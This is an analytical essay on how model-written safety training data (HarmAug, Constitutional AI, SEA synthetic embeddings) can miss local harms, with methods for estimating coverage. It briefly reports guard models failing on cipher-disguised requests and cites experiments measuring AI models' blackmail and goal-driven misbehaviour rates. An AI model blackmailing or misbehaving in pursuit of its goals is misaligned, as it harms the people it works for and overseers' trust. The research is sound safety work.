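In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) wanted a guard model small enough to run on a phone. They had a 2-billion-parameter model write 100,000 harmful requests, guided by examples from an existing labelled dataset. Two other models wrote a refusal and a harmful answer to each request, and an 8-billion-parameter guard model labelled the results. The researchers trained the small guard, which has 435 million parameters, on this material and the original dataset.

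Across four tests, its average score rose from 0.796 to 0.836 on a scale where 1 means catching every harmful item without false alarms. The gains shrank as the generated set grew, which the researchers suggest may be due to repetition. They also sorted the requests by similarity and found 332 groups in the enlarged dataset, compared with 65 in the original. This count measures variety, but not whether the dataset includes local harms.

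The marks for the five methods look like this:

| Method | From outside | From a model |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written red teaming | The instruction; the conversations used to train the classifier | Questions, answers and flags |
| Constitutional AI | Principles, sample criticisms and 42,496 prompts | Most prompts; all answers, criticisms, revisions and harm labels |
| Reasoning about a policy | The policy; prompts sorted by category | Reasoning, answers and filtering |
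| Self-written guidelines | A small set of labelled prompts | Further prompts, the guideline, the choice of version and the training answers |
| HarmAug | The original labelled dataset | New requests (seeded), answers and labels |

Training on synthetic embeddings needs the same marks.

### What developers disclose

An outside auditor cannot fill in such a table for most commercial models. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, as Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* lists synthetic data among the sources to disclose. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as generators, along with unnamed internal and third-party models. OpenAI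 used unnamed models to add data in languages and subjects where material is scarce, and says that they may write safety examples. It doesn't disclose the languages, the amounts, or how much of the safety material started from human examples.

Other developers disclose less about their generators. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists synthetic text, but *Claude Opus 5*, an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, notes that Anthropic does not name the models that produced it. For Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic refers only to synthetic data "generated by other models". Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also lists AI-generated data among its sources. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* reports that 46 models appear to have no summary. California also has a disclosure law, and PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures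 Under California Statute* (2026) found the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic similarly general.

Research posts can be much more useful. In January 2026, Anthropic said that Claude uses its constitution, a long document on how the company wants it to behave, to write training conversations and answers and to rank possible responses. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes one such pipeline in six steps. The researchers divided the constitution into sections and generated situations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma. Claude drafted the user's prompt, reviewed it, answered it, and then rewrote the answer with reference to the relevant section. An auditor can use this description to mark who wrote what at every step. People wrote the constitution and the instructions, and Claude wrote nearly everything else.

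### When the critic has the same gaps

Self-critique can correct some failures. A model may have learned a fact but fail to use it while doing another task, as in the longer tasks of Choi and colleagues. Asking the model to look for harm in its own answer may lead it to use the fact. This cannot work if the model has never learned the fact. A model that treats a slur as the name of a food when it writes an answer will probably do the same when it criticises the answer, because both steps rely on the same training.

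Kutasov and colleagues had this kind of trouble with model-written examples meant to stop Claude from misbehaving in pursuit of its goals. They kept only the examples that a judge approved, and misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. Selecting examples with a preference model worked even worse. They believe this was because the preference model resembled Claude and was itself poorly calibrated on how to behave in these situations.

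In a second case, HarmAug, the large guard that supplied the labels and the small guard that learned from them both did badly on requests disguised with a cipher, despite the 100,000 generated examples. Further training on 25 collected examples, mixed with ordinary data to preserve its other abilities, largely fixed the problem in the small guard, but the large one still did badly. Coded slurs may be harder to fix because each has its own meaning, so they lack a shared pattern, like a cipher's, that a few examples can teach.

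### Counting what gets through

Suppose people from one country list 100 local harms without consulting the model. Thirty of them appear in the generated prompts, and the critic recognises half of those. For simplicity, assume that every first answer is unsafe and that only recognition leads to a good revision:

100 harms × 30% in the prompts × 50% recognised = 15 correct training examples

The other 85 harms have no correct example. Seventy never appeared in a prompt, and the critic missed the other 15. Those 15 may do more damage than the 70, because in Constitutional AI the revised answer goes into the training data whether or not the critic found the problem. The model may then learn the unsafe answer as an approved one.

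Running the critic again helps if its misses are random. If it has a 50% chance of catching each harm on each attempt, four independent attempts would catch about 28 of the 30 harms. But if it misses the same 15 every time because it lacks the facts, four attempts would still miss all 15. An auditor can easily check which is happening by running the critic several times and seeing whether it misses the same harms.

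Correlation between the generator and the critic changes the count in a less obvious way. Suppose the critic can recognise 50 of the 100 harms overall. If its knowledge is unrelated to the generator's, it will recognise about 15 of the 30 in the prompts. If both learned from similar text, the 30 harms that the generator wrote about are likely to be ones the critic knows too, so more of them get a correct example. The last column shows what happens when people then write prompts for the 70 missing harms:

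| What the critic can recognise | Correct examples from the 30 generated harms | Further correct examples if people add the other 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 harms, unrelated to the generator's 30 | 15 | 35 |
| 50 harms, including 27 of the generator's 30 | 27 | 23 |
| Only the generator's 30 | 30 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the critic looks perfect on the generated prompts but is useless on everything else, so its accuracy should be measured on harms from the independent list. Judges and guard models need the same check on dialects and coded words. If the gaps are shared, prompts from local people will not be enough, because somebody also has to supply the right answers or give the critic the missing facts.

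### Whether a general principle can reach an unlisted harm

Defenders of self-critique can reply that nobody needs to list every harm. A principle such as "consider whether this advice could cause offence or danger where the user is" doesn't mention chrysanthemums, but it might prompt a critic to consider what they mean in France. Anthropic prefers broad principles to narrow rules because it wants its models to handle situations nobody foresaw.

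There is good evidence that principles generalise. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs, its rate of blackmail in a test fell from 65% to 19%, although the constitution does not directly mention the test scenarios. Leaving out the final rewrite against the constitution in their six-step pipeline raised the rate of misconduct from about 1% to 19%. OpenAI also reports that its policy training carried over well to unfamiliar kinds of safety problems.

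A model trained on vast amounts of English text has learned what blackmail is and that people condemn it, so the principle had to change what the model did with that knowledge. With a coded slur, the model may have fully learned not to demean anyone without having learned that the word is demeaning. Anthropic makes a similar distinction when it says that its more specific guidelines often contain detailed knowledge that Claude lacks by default. A principle could still help indirectly, by getting the critic to admit uncertainty about local usage or look the word up, but the fact would then come from outside the model.

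To test the reply, a developer would need people who know the place to collect local harms, and would have to keep those harms out of the prompts, principles and examples. The critic would review the same unsafe answers with no principle, with a general principle, and with that principle plus the relevant local fact. It would also review harmless answers on the same subjects, so that the developer could measure how often it raises false alarms. Local people would then judge whether each criticism identified the actual harm.

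If the general principle clearly helped the critic recognize local harms without causing many more false alarms, the critic already had the knowledge and needed only prompting to use it. If recognition improved only when the critic received the local fact, the developer would have to collect such facts. In the first case, the developer would still need to train a model on the revised answers and test it on other local harms from the same place.

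## Training on synthetic embeddings in place of real images and sounds

A request to a model that takes in images, video or sound can be harmful even when its text looks harmless. For example, someone can send a picture of a weapon with a question that never names it. Lu and colleagues cite evidence that safety training on text works mainly when the text itself contains the harm. Generated pictures could replace costly real ones, but some kinds of input have no good generator. Their method, SEA, uses the model being trained to produce a synthetic embedding in place of the picture, so the model's knowledge limits the data even more directly than in self-critique.

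### From a picture to numbers

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of input inside a model. Inputs with similar content usually get similar numbers, so two photographs of dogs will be closer together than a dog and a bus. The models in the SEA experiments have three parts. An encoder turns the image, video or sound into an embedding. A projector converts that embedding into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then reads the result together with the user's text and writes an answer:

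y = LLM(P(M(z)), x)

Here z is the picture, M is the encoder, P is the projector, x is the user's text and y is the answer. Instead of using z, SEA searches for numbers that the encoder could have produced. Lu and colleagues chose to work with the encoder's output because most developers keep the encoder fixed in later training, while the projector often changes.

### Making one embedding

The process starts with a dataset of harmful requests in text. In a request about a bomb, for example, GPT-4o-mini picks out the harmful phrase, "bomb", labels it a product rather than an activity, and rewrites the request to mention only "this product". If the phrase describes an activity, GPT-4o-mini also expands it into a full sentence, because models tend to describe pictures in sentences.

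The researchers then prepare two questions, each with a target answer. In the content control sample, the question is what product the image shows, and the target answer names a bomb. In the style control sample, the question is what style the image has, and the target answer is a style picked at random, such as "hand-drawn" or "photograph". The style sample adds variety, because without it the image model described every embedding as a black and white photograph.

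The search begins with the embedding of a blank image. The model itself stays fixed, and only the embedding E changes, in small steps that reduce the loss:

L(E) = −½ [log Pr(content answer | content question, P(E)) + log Pr(style answer | style question, P(E))]

The loss is the mean negative log-probability of the wanted descriptions, given the embedding. If the model assigns the two descriptions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the loss is about 1.15. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, it is about 0.16, and it would be zero if both were 1.

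Every ten steps, the researchers check what the model says about the embedding. They stop once the model names the style and the content. A product must match exactly, but an activity can be off by one word. If the search never meets these criteria, they keep the last embedding.

### Safety training without the encoder

Each training example combines an embedding with the rewritten request and a safe answer. During training, the embedding skips the encoder and goes straight to the projector, so the model computes y = LLM(P(E), x). Because the request no longer names the harm, only the embedding contains that information.

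Lu and colleagues took 2,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless examples from SafeRLHF, an existing text dataset. Many of its approved answers to harmful requests were still harmful, so they had a Llama 2 model write new ones. An auditor would provisionally mark the requests "outside" until they had checked how SafeRLHF obtained them, and would mark the extracted phrases, embeddings and new answers "model". Local knowledge can enter only through the requests. The styles used for sound are also narrow, since all four specify a speaker of English.

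### How well it worked

The search usually succeeded. The fourth column below gives the share of answers that still contained the content when the researchers reworded the question in three ways.

| Model | Input | Search succeeded | Held under reworded questions | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Images | 98.17% | 87.76% | 23.86 s |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Video | 93.67% | 69.52% | 20.37 s |
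| Qwen2-Audio-7B | Sound | 98.37% | 97.15% | 12.06 s |

The video result is the weakest, since about three in ten of the reworded answers lost the content.

The researchers tested safety with MM-SafetyBench, a set of harmful requests paired with generated pictures. In its hardest task, the harmful phrase is also written on the picture. The table gives attack success rates for the image model and its score on MME, a general test of models that take in images. Higher MME scores are better.

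| Training | Picture only | Picture with phrase | MME |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.20% | 62.78% | 1486 |
| Fine-tuning, text only | 5.57% | 37.69% | 1157 |
| Fine-tuning, generated images | 1.35% | 3.10% | 979 |
| Fine-tuning, VLGuard (mostly real images) | 4.73% | 11.16% | 1304 |
| Fine-tuning, SEA | 0.74% | 2.74% | 1114 |
| Preference training, text only | 22.60% | 52.84% | 1433 |
| Preference training, generated images | 13.76% | 41.95% | 1420 |
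| Preference training, SEA | 6.56% | 23.20% | 1463 |

The rate fell from 62.78% to 2.74% on a task that a model can pass by reading the phrase. The picture-only task is closer to a user sending an unlabelled photograph. On that task, fine-tuning on text alone already cut the rate to 5.57%, which left SEA little room to improve. The preference-training results are better evidence that the embeddings help, because SEA cut the rate from 22.60% to 6.56%.

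SEA also did better than VLGuard, a dataset of about 3,000 examples. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because a model may misread a real image, whereas SEA picks embeddings that the model already reads as intended. Their explanation is plausible, but VLGuard also has different requests and answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of real images. The runs with generated images isolate the effect of images better because they used the same text examples as SEA, and with fine-tuning their results were very close to SEA's.

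SEA fine-tuning lowered the MME score by a quarter, although the score on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, rose slightly from 30.44 to 31.88. Preference training with SEA kept nearly all of the MME score, but almost a quarter of the hardest attacks still succeeded. Lu and colleagues recommend preference training because it preserves general ability. These general tests don't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests.

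Results for sound were similar. On the hardest task, the attack success rate fell from 34.31% to 16.45% after fine-tuning on text and to 1.77% after SEA fine-tuning. With preference training, however, generated speech led to a slightly lower rate than SEA, 2.42% against 4.15%. For video, the rate on the hardest task was 0.22% after SEA fine-tuning and 13.47% after fine-tuning on text. It is less clear how much the video model improved over its untreated version, because the paper lists the untreated model's rate on videos without added text as 20.18% in one table and 64.42% in another.

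### Does a person need to see the bomb?

SEA assumes that only the model needs to recognize a bomb in the embedding. This is reasonable for training, since the projector and the language model receive numbers in the same format whether the embedding is synthetic or comes from a real image. In the appendix, the image model even described a lit fuse when the researchers had specified only a bomb and a drawing style.

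But the loss measures only whether the description is right, so the embedding may not resemble that of any real picture. The search could find an embedding that works like the written word "bomb", and a language model that has read about bombs could add the fuse to the description. The training protects people only if a real photograph produces an embedding close enough to trigger the same refusal. The results on generated pictures suggest that this happens for familiar harms.

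Lu and colleagues measured distances only among the synthetic embeddings, not between those embeddings and real images. In the image model, the style samples increased variety very slightly, raising the average cosine distance, a measure of how much two lists of numbers differ in direction, from 0.03023 to 0.03109.

The nearest later test is in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which adapts image models to new tasks by training a few extra embeddings. When the researchers withheld an object's name, the trained embeddings ended up closest to pieces of real images of that object. So an optimised embedding can take on visual content, at least in a method that learns from example images, but SEA learns only from descriptions.

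Distance may also matter for safety. *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (2025) found that models with a larger gap between their image and text embeddings were more likely to answer harmful prompts unsafely. But comparing averages would not be enough to measure closeness. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision-Language Embeddings* (2026) found that, in models that embed images and text separately, the difference in averages explained most of the gap but not the whole mismatch.

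### The ignorance assumption in the published paper

In their preprint, Lu and colleagues gave only the intuition about the bomb. In the final version, published in July 2025, they also state the ignorance assumption. They acknowledge that the search tends to fail where the model lacks knowledge, but argue that even a model without safety training would struggle to give harmful guidance in those cases. They conclude that keeping the failed embeddings "does not compromise safety", though it may reduce general ability. In the appendix, they make the same argument about embeddings that made the model hallucinate.

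An earlier method from the same research group, *Eraser* (2024), rests on a similar assumption but removes the harmful knowledge on purpose.

Lu and colleagues partly qualify their argument in the paper's limitations section, where they expect SEA to fail on threats in a local dialect and on foods that are poisonous in one country. They suggest filtering out the failed embeddings, but say it is still crucial that the model perceive such harms and refuse related requests. They leave open how to achieve this with few resources. Their filter would remove the examples of local harm from the training data, so a developer would do better to save the list of failures and give it to people with local knowledge. The list is a free but incomplete record of what the model lacks.

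### Knowing the word and knowing the look

The list would be incomplete because a search can succeed for the wrong reason. Suppose people in one region eat a wild root that is poisonous unless they prepare it properly. The text dataset contains a malicious request about the root and a safe answer.

If the model has learned both the root's name and its appearance, the search will probably find numbers similar to those the encoder produces for a photograph of the root. The model should then also refuse requests that include real photographs, as it apparently does for bombs.

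A model may instead have read about the root without ever connecting the name to a picture. The search can still succeed, because the loss only measures whether the model produces the name. The embedding passes every check and a filter for failures keeps it, so the dataset appears to cover the root. But when a user sends a photograph, the model interprets the encoder's output as some ordinary vegetable, and the refusal it learned is never triggered.

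If the model has learned neither the root's name nor its appearance, the search may fail, or it may make the model output the letters of the name without any meaning attached. The model won't recognize the root in a photograph either. A malicious user can still explain the root in the prompt and get help with the rest, and a cook who asks in good faith how to prepare it gets no warning.

What I have described for a model that knows only the word, or neither, is inference.

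Lu and colleagues did not test local harms, and their choice of categories makes their results even less informative about such harms. They left out MM-SafetyBench's political lobbying, health, legal, financial and government categories, which they considered too strict. *CuRSE-Bench* later scored some of the same material with model judges, some of them told to judge from a North American, South Asian or East Asian point of view. For illegal activity, which SEA's tests include, average harm scores were 7.8 to 8.1 out of 10 with a regional point of view and 8.0 without one. For health advice, they were 3.2 to 4.1 with a regional point of view and 6.8 without one. SEA's tests therefore omit some of the categories where the judge's point of view matters most.

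There is better evidence that a model can know something by name without recognizing it in a picture, or the reverse. *BLEnD-Vis* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on multiple-choice questions about everyday life in 16 regions. One version of each question named a food or custom and asked where it belonged, and another replaced the name with a generated picture. The models answered 52.03% of the named questions and 69.82% of the picture questions correctly, but got both versions right only 42.19% of the time. If success on one version were unrelated to success on the other, the models' scores would imply about 37%, so a correct answer to the named version was a poor predictor of a correct answer to the picture version. Scores on the named questions ranged from 77.42% for the United States to 35.48% for North Korea. Background details may partly explain the higher picture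 scores, since the image generator was given the region for each picture.

A model can also know what something looks like without being able to describe it accurately. In *Modal Aphasia* (Aerni, Swanson and colleagues, 2025), ChatGPT-5 drew famous film posters from memory and separately described them. It failed about 6% of the checks on the drawings and 45% of those on the descriptions. If models that take in images but cannot produce them have the same weakness, one might recognise the root by sight but not by name. SEA starts from the name, so it would have no way to reach that knowledge.

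Models can still apply what they learn from text to pictures. *SEA-Guard* (2026), a guard model for South-East Asia that is unrelated to SEA, had no safety training on images but performed well on some tests that combine images and text, especially one about household tasks. Tan and colleagues likewise found that training on text generally improved answers about pictures. It is still unclear whether this extends to objects that a model has rarely or never seen.

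### A test with photographs

An experiment could settle this by asking people from several regions to choose objects that can cause harm there, such as poisonous foods or items used as insults. They would take new photographs of these objects and of harmless lookalikes, with no writing in the pictures of the harmful objects. Familiar dangerous objects would serve as a comparison.

1. **Sort the objects.** Before any training, ask the model about each object by name, then show it a photograph without the name. This identifies the objects it knows by word and look, by word only, by look only, or not at all.
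2. **Build and measure the embeddings.** Run SEA on each name. Then check whether the real photographs closest to each embedding show the right object.
3. **Train five versions.** Leave one copy of the model untreated. Train the others on text alone, on SEA embeddings, on SEA embeddings shuffled between objects, and on real photographs, with the same requests and answers throughout.
4. **Test on new photographs.** Include malicious requests, with and without the local facts in the prompt, as well as good-faith questions that call for a warning and harmless questions about the lookalikes. Local people judge the answers.

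The matched examples could follow *TokenSwap* (2026), which replaces words in requests with images and leaves the answers unchanged. *Multimodal Cultural Safety* (2025), which tested 21 models on scenes from different cultures, could supply some of the situations. The experimenters would probably have to rebuild SEA from the paper, because Lu and colleagues' project page lists the code and data as "coming soon" and provides only the video and audio test set.

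The shuffled embeddings are needed because a model might learn to refuse any vague question that comes with an image. If they work as well as the correct ones, the content of the embeddings didn't cause the improvement. If SEA matches real photographs for objects the model knows by both name and appearance, but does no better than text for objects it knows only by name, the model's recognition of an embedding is not enough, and developers need real pictures of local objects. If SEA matches real photographs for both groups, the intuition holds more widely than the argument about the root implies.

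The untreated model is also given the open-book test described earlier, this time on objects it can't recognize by name or appearance. If it gives a malicious user useful help when the prompt supplies the local facts, the failed embeddings correspond to harms that still need safety data.

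## Estimating what a generated dataset leaves out

SEA's failed searches at least leave a list. When a generator writes text prompts, a harm it never mentions leaves no trace, and 100,000 fluent prompts will look complete to anyone who doesn't know the place. An auditor can estimate what is missing in two ways. Statistics on the dataset show how much new material the generator would produce if it kept going. Comparing the dataset with a list that local people made without the generator shows how many of their concerns the dataset includes.

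### The chance that a harm never comes up

Suppose that each prompt has the same probability p of being about a particular harm, and that the prompts are independent of one another. Each prompt is about something else with probability 1 − p, so the chance that the harm is missing from all N prompts is:

(1 − p)^N

HarmAug's developers generated 100,000 requests. For a dataset of that size, the formula gives:

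| Probability p of the harm in each prompt | Chance that 100,000 prompts miss it | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of including it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Under 0.01% | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 37% | About 300,000 |
| 1 in a million | About 90% | About 3 million |
| 0 | 100% | No number is enough |

Generating more prompts works for the first three rows, at growing expense, but it won't produce a harm whose probability is zero. An auditor can't tell from a harm's absence alone whether its probability is one in a million or zero. The odds of a harm appearing are usually worse than the table suggests, because generators repeat themselves. If most prompts are close variants of one another, 100,000 of them cover no more than a much smaller independent sample.

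Naming a subject in the instructions can make a model far more likely to write about it, provided the model has the information, but adding examples can have the opposite effect. *SeeGULL* (2023) built a list of stereotypes from many parts of the world by showing a language model known stereotypes and having it propose new ones. The model saw between one and five examples at a time, and the more it saw, the fewer different stereotypes it produced. A developer who gives a generator five well-known harms to imitate may therefore get fewer of the rare ones.

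### What Good–Turing estimates

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a way to estimate the probability of unseen possibilities while breaking Enigma ciphers during the Second World War. To apply it, an auditor groups the prompts by harm, counts the harms that appear exactly once, and divides by the total number of prompts. The result estimates the missing mass, the probability that the generator's next prompt will be about a harm not yet in the dataset.

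This works because, when you take one prompt out of the dataset, the others lack its harm only if that harm appeared exactly once. The share of prompts whose harm appears only once therefore shows how often a prompt adds a new harm.

A small missing mass can still include many harms. Suppose 4,000 local harms each have a one-in-a-million chance of being the subject of any prompt a generator writes, and its other prompts cover global harms that soon appear many times. Among 100,000 prompts, about 381 of the local harms will appear, 362 of them exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 362 / 100,000, or 0.36%, which matches the combined probability of the 3,619 harms still missing. But the dataset lacks over 90% of the local harms that the generator could have written about.

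The estimate also has a margin of error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − γ, the estimate differs from the true missing mass by no more than:

1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ) / N)

With 100,000 prompts and 95% confidence, the margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points, so an estimate of 0.36% guarantees only that the missing mass is below about 2%. This guarantee covers the worst case. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that the expected values of the estimate and the missing mass are very close. Both results assume that samples are independent, and near-copies violate that assumption.

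A related method estimates the number of missing items instead of their combined probability. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed form of Good–Turing to predict how many more items a model would express with further sampling. It then divides the number of items seen so far by the sum of the seen and predicted items. A ratio near 1 means that most of the model's accessible knowledge has already appeared. For the 4,000 local harms, an accurate ratio would be just under 10%, which is a much better warning than a missing mass of 0.36%.

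Neither method can detect a harm that the generator would never write about. If the world contained another 4,000 local harms that the generator had no chance of producing, every figure in the example would stay the same. If a generator keeps writing about the same 50 global harms, soon none of them will appear only once, and the estimated missing mass will be zero, the best possible result.

### Measuring coverage against an outside list

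Coverage is the share of an independently collected list of harms that appears in the dataset. If people in one country report 200 local harms without seeing the generator's output, and an auditor finds 60 of them in the dataset, coverage is 30%.

A different 200 harms from the same people would have given a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show how much this chance variation matters. With a measured share c, a list of n items and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it runs from the lower to the upper value of:

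[c + z²/2n ± z √(c(1 − c)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 60 out of 200, Wilson's interval is about 24% to 37%. Unlike the simplest textbook interval, it works for small or extreme results. If a dataset contains none of 20 harms reported in one dialect, the simplest formula gives 0% to 0%, while Wilson's gives 0% to 16%.

The interval is calculated as if the 200 harms were a random sample of what people there would report. If ten friends supplied 20 each, their lists will overlap a lot, and the real uncertainty is greater than the interval indicates. The interval also doesn't correct for asking the wrong people. A list collected only from students will probably miss frauds that target pensioners, however many students contribute.

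Coverage and the Good–Turing estimate of missing mass are most useful together. If coverage is low but the estimated missing mass is large, the generator can still produce new material, and running it longer may help. If coverage is low and the estimated missing mass is close to zero, more prompts from the same instructions will mostly repeat what is already in the dataset. The auditor can then name the country or general subject of some missing harms in the prompt and see whether the model produces them, which would show that it already contained information about them.

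### Deciding what counts as a match

A coverage figure depends heavily on how strictly the auditor matches items. If a dataset has 500 prompts about rental fraud and none involves jeonse, matching by category would still count jeonse fraud as covered, although no prompt mentions the deposit or how a landlord might misuse it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) has the same difficulty. It checks whether companies' filings had disclosed the kinds of risk behind 1,901 AI incidents. It matches by type of risk and acknowledges that matching the actual text would have counted fewer incidents as covered.

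Breaking each harm into parts first makes comparison easier. For stereotypes, *A Comprehensive Framework to Operationalize Social Stereotypes for Responsible AI Evaluations* (Davani, Pérez-Urbina and colleagues, 2025) separates the target group, the attribute, the link between them, the people who hold the belief, and the context that gives it meaning. Other harms need different parts. For a fraud, they could be the institution, the method and the victim. For a taboo, they could be the act, the occasion and the place.

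An auditor could then proceed as follows:

1. **Collect the variants.** Local people add spellings, transliterations and dialect forms to each item, so that a search doesn't miss "전세" because it looked only for "jeonse".
2. **Find candidates.** A search by keyword and by similarity of meaning picks out the prompts closest to each item.
3. **Judge the candidates.** Two people who know the place separately mark each one as the same harm, the same general category, or unrelated, and then discuss their disagreements.
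4. **Report two figures.** Strict coverage counts only the same harm. Loose coverage also includes the same category.

A model can do the second step, but it shouldn't make the final decision in the third. If it shares the generator's gaps, it may miss a real match because it doesn't recognise that two names refer to the same custom. *Going PLACES* acknowledges a similar risk in its own analysis, where a model grouped participants' comments into themes. People checked the themes it found, but could not tell whether it had missed coherent non-Western themes.

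### The local list is incomplete too

People leave out harms because they have forgotten them, are ashamed to mention them, or have never experienced them. A second team working separately in the same community can show roughly how many are missing. If the first team lists 200 harms and the second lists 150, with 50 on both lists, then the first team found a third of the second team's harms. This suggests that the first list contains about a third of all the harms people there could report. The total would then be about 600, of which the two lists together contain 300.

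This calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every harm is equally easy to find. Well-known harms usually end up on both lists, so the true total is probably higher than 600. The generator is probably also least likely to write about the obscure harms that both teams miss. If so, the dataset's coverage of all the community's harms is probably lower than its 30% coverage of the list.

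### What people added to existing lists

Research on stereotypes gives some idea of how large the gaps can be. For *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement*, Dev, Goyal and colleagues (2023) surveyed students in India at public universities that reserve places for disadvantaged social groups. In each of four regions (north, south, east and west), they sent out 100 surveys at an urban university and 100 at a suburban one. Each student wrote 5 to 15 stereotypes in their own words, giving a group and an attribute for each. The 655 valid responses produced SPICE, a list of over 2,000 stereotypes.

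The researchers compared SPICE with two earlier lists. For one, researchers had paired Indian identities with attributes from a dictionary, and annotators had marked which pairs were real stereotypes. The other was *SeeGULL*. Together, the earlier lists had stereotypes about only 27 identity terms, and SPICE added about 500 more. Even for the 17 state identities found in all three, the earlier lists had a combined 33 stereotypes, and SPICE added over 140. If all 33 also appear in SPICE, the earlier lists covered at most about 19% of what the students reported about those states.

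Local people had checked both earlier lists, but checking removes false entries without filling gaps. As Dev and colleagues point out, an annotator who sees only a proposed stereotype can confirm or reject it but cannot add one that nobody proposed.

Stereotypes missing from a generated list can still affect how language models behave. The researchers gave four older models pairs of sentences, such as one about a Punjabi person buying a cake and one about a loud person buying a cake, and checked whether the models took the first to imply the second. When they added regional stereotypes from SPICE to those on the earlier lists, the share of such unjustified inferences rose for all four models, in one case from 7.5% to 16.0%.

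In *SAFARI*, Verma, Ammah and colleagues (2026) sought out people who might never fill in a written survey. They worked with two local organisations to interview 410 people by phone in Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, with quotas for the main ethnic groups. Interviewers spoke each person's preferred language and asked for 10 to 15 stereotypes, with no more than three about any one group. The interviews produced 3,534 stereotypes in English and 3,206 across 15 local languages.

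The Swahili part shares only four identity terms with *SeeGULL Multilingual*, an earlier resource that researchers built with a language model and human annotators, and adds 168 new ones. By this count, the earlier resource covers about 2% of the groups people mentioned, but its coverage of stereotypes could be higher or lower.

Participants also rated how offensive and how common each stereotype was. An auditor can use these ratings to weight coverage, because a dataset with the 60 most damaging harms out of 200 is much better than one with the 60 mildest. The interviewers noticed that stereotypes often became less offensive when translated into English, which is a good reason to match and rate items in the original language.

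Both comparisons use lists that researchers made with older models, and a current generator might do considerably better. Verma and colleagues found that leading models of late 2025 endorsed many of the stereotypes in a test like the Indian one. In English, the endorsement rate for stereotypes from Kenya was 28.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 36.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. Recent models have evidently learned at least some of this material, although endorsing a stereotype in a test is much easier than producing it unprompted.

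### New kinds of harm in image generation

*Going PLACES* extends the comparison to image generators. Its researchers worked with universities in Cape Coast in Ghana, Kano in Nigeria, and Mangalore and Phagwara in India, avoiding the largest Indian cities. At least 524 people took part. After workshops on AI safety and local norms, students wrote prompts, looked at up to 12 images for each, and submitted the harmful ones with an explanation. They submitted 26,139 prompt-image pairs, which included about 20,500 different prompts.

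The researchers compared these with prompts from *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024), an open online contest with the same interface. Over half of that contest's participants were in North America, and almost none were in Africa. The two collections have only 83 prompts in common, but this is a poor measure of how many harms they share, because people rarely use identical wording even for the same idea. A map of the prompts by meaning is more informative. Violence, nudity and professions appeared in both collections, while some clusters came only from Ghana and Nigeria, or only from Karnataka, the state that includes Mangalore. The contest prompts were also written by people, so the comparison doesn't show what a generator would miss.

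At least one cultural reference appeared in 74% of the contest prompts but in only 58% of those from the four universities. Counting references would have given the wrong impression, because the contest prompts referred heavily to art, whereas the university prompts had more references to food, places, rituals and law.

The students also found failures that the submission form had no category for. In 15.3% of submissions, they chose "other" for the type of harm or the method of attack and explained it in their own words. Some of these images showed something illegal locally, such as keeping peacocks as pets in India. Others showed someone breaking a taboo, such as Ga fishermen in Ghana going out on a Tuesday. A model shouldn't necessarily refuse to draw these, and the researchers leave open how it should respond. But nothing in the form's categories would have led a generator to propose them.

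*Amplifying Global Voices* (Rashid, Nakatumba-Nabende and colleagues, 2026) collected 10,044 text queries in seven languages from 213 experts in six African countries, including teachers and health workers. The base version of Google's Gemma model detected culturally unsafe queries only 32% of the time on average, so a safety pipeline that used it as a judge would have missed most of them.

### Can automated search find a missing category?

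Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, disputes the conclusion some people draw from several studies in which automated red teaming found more failures than human red teamers at lower cost, namely that human testers are becoming unnecessary. Gaikwad argues that the people who build a test choose which harms to list, and that their choices mostly reflect the English language, American and British law, and Western institutions. A test built from that list rarely brings up harms the list omits. Automation makes the search of the list more thorough but doesn't reveal missing categories, because noticing one usually takes familiarity with a place where the harm occurs.

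Gaikwad draws on the history of cryptography and medicine. For about two decades, academic cryptographers concentrated on the mathematics of security systems. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and traced almost all of it to errors in implementation, deployment and human procedure. In medicine, from 1977 to 1993, American regulators kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, so data on doses and side effects came mainly from men. These cases show that competent specialists can overlook a whole category of problems for years. They are weaker evidence about a language model, which may have been trained on what people outside the specialty wrote.

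In Singapore's regional red-teaming challenge, outside experts added to an existing list of bias categories. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, brought together 54 experts in language, society and culture from nine Asian countries in late 2024 to test four models for bias. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the workshops began with categories from an American benchmark, which the experts discussed and ranked for their own countries. Indian participants added caste, and Vietnamese participants raised bias against young people, the reverse of the age bias usually discussed in the West. A loose comparison would have counted bias against young people as covered, since the American list already included age.

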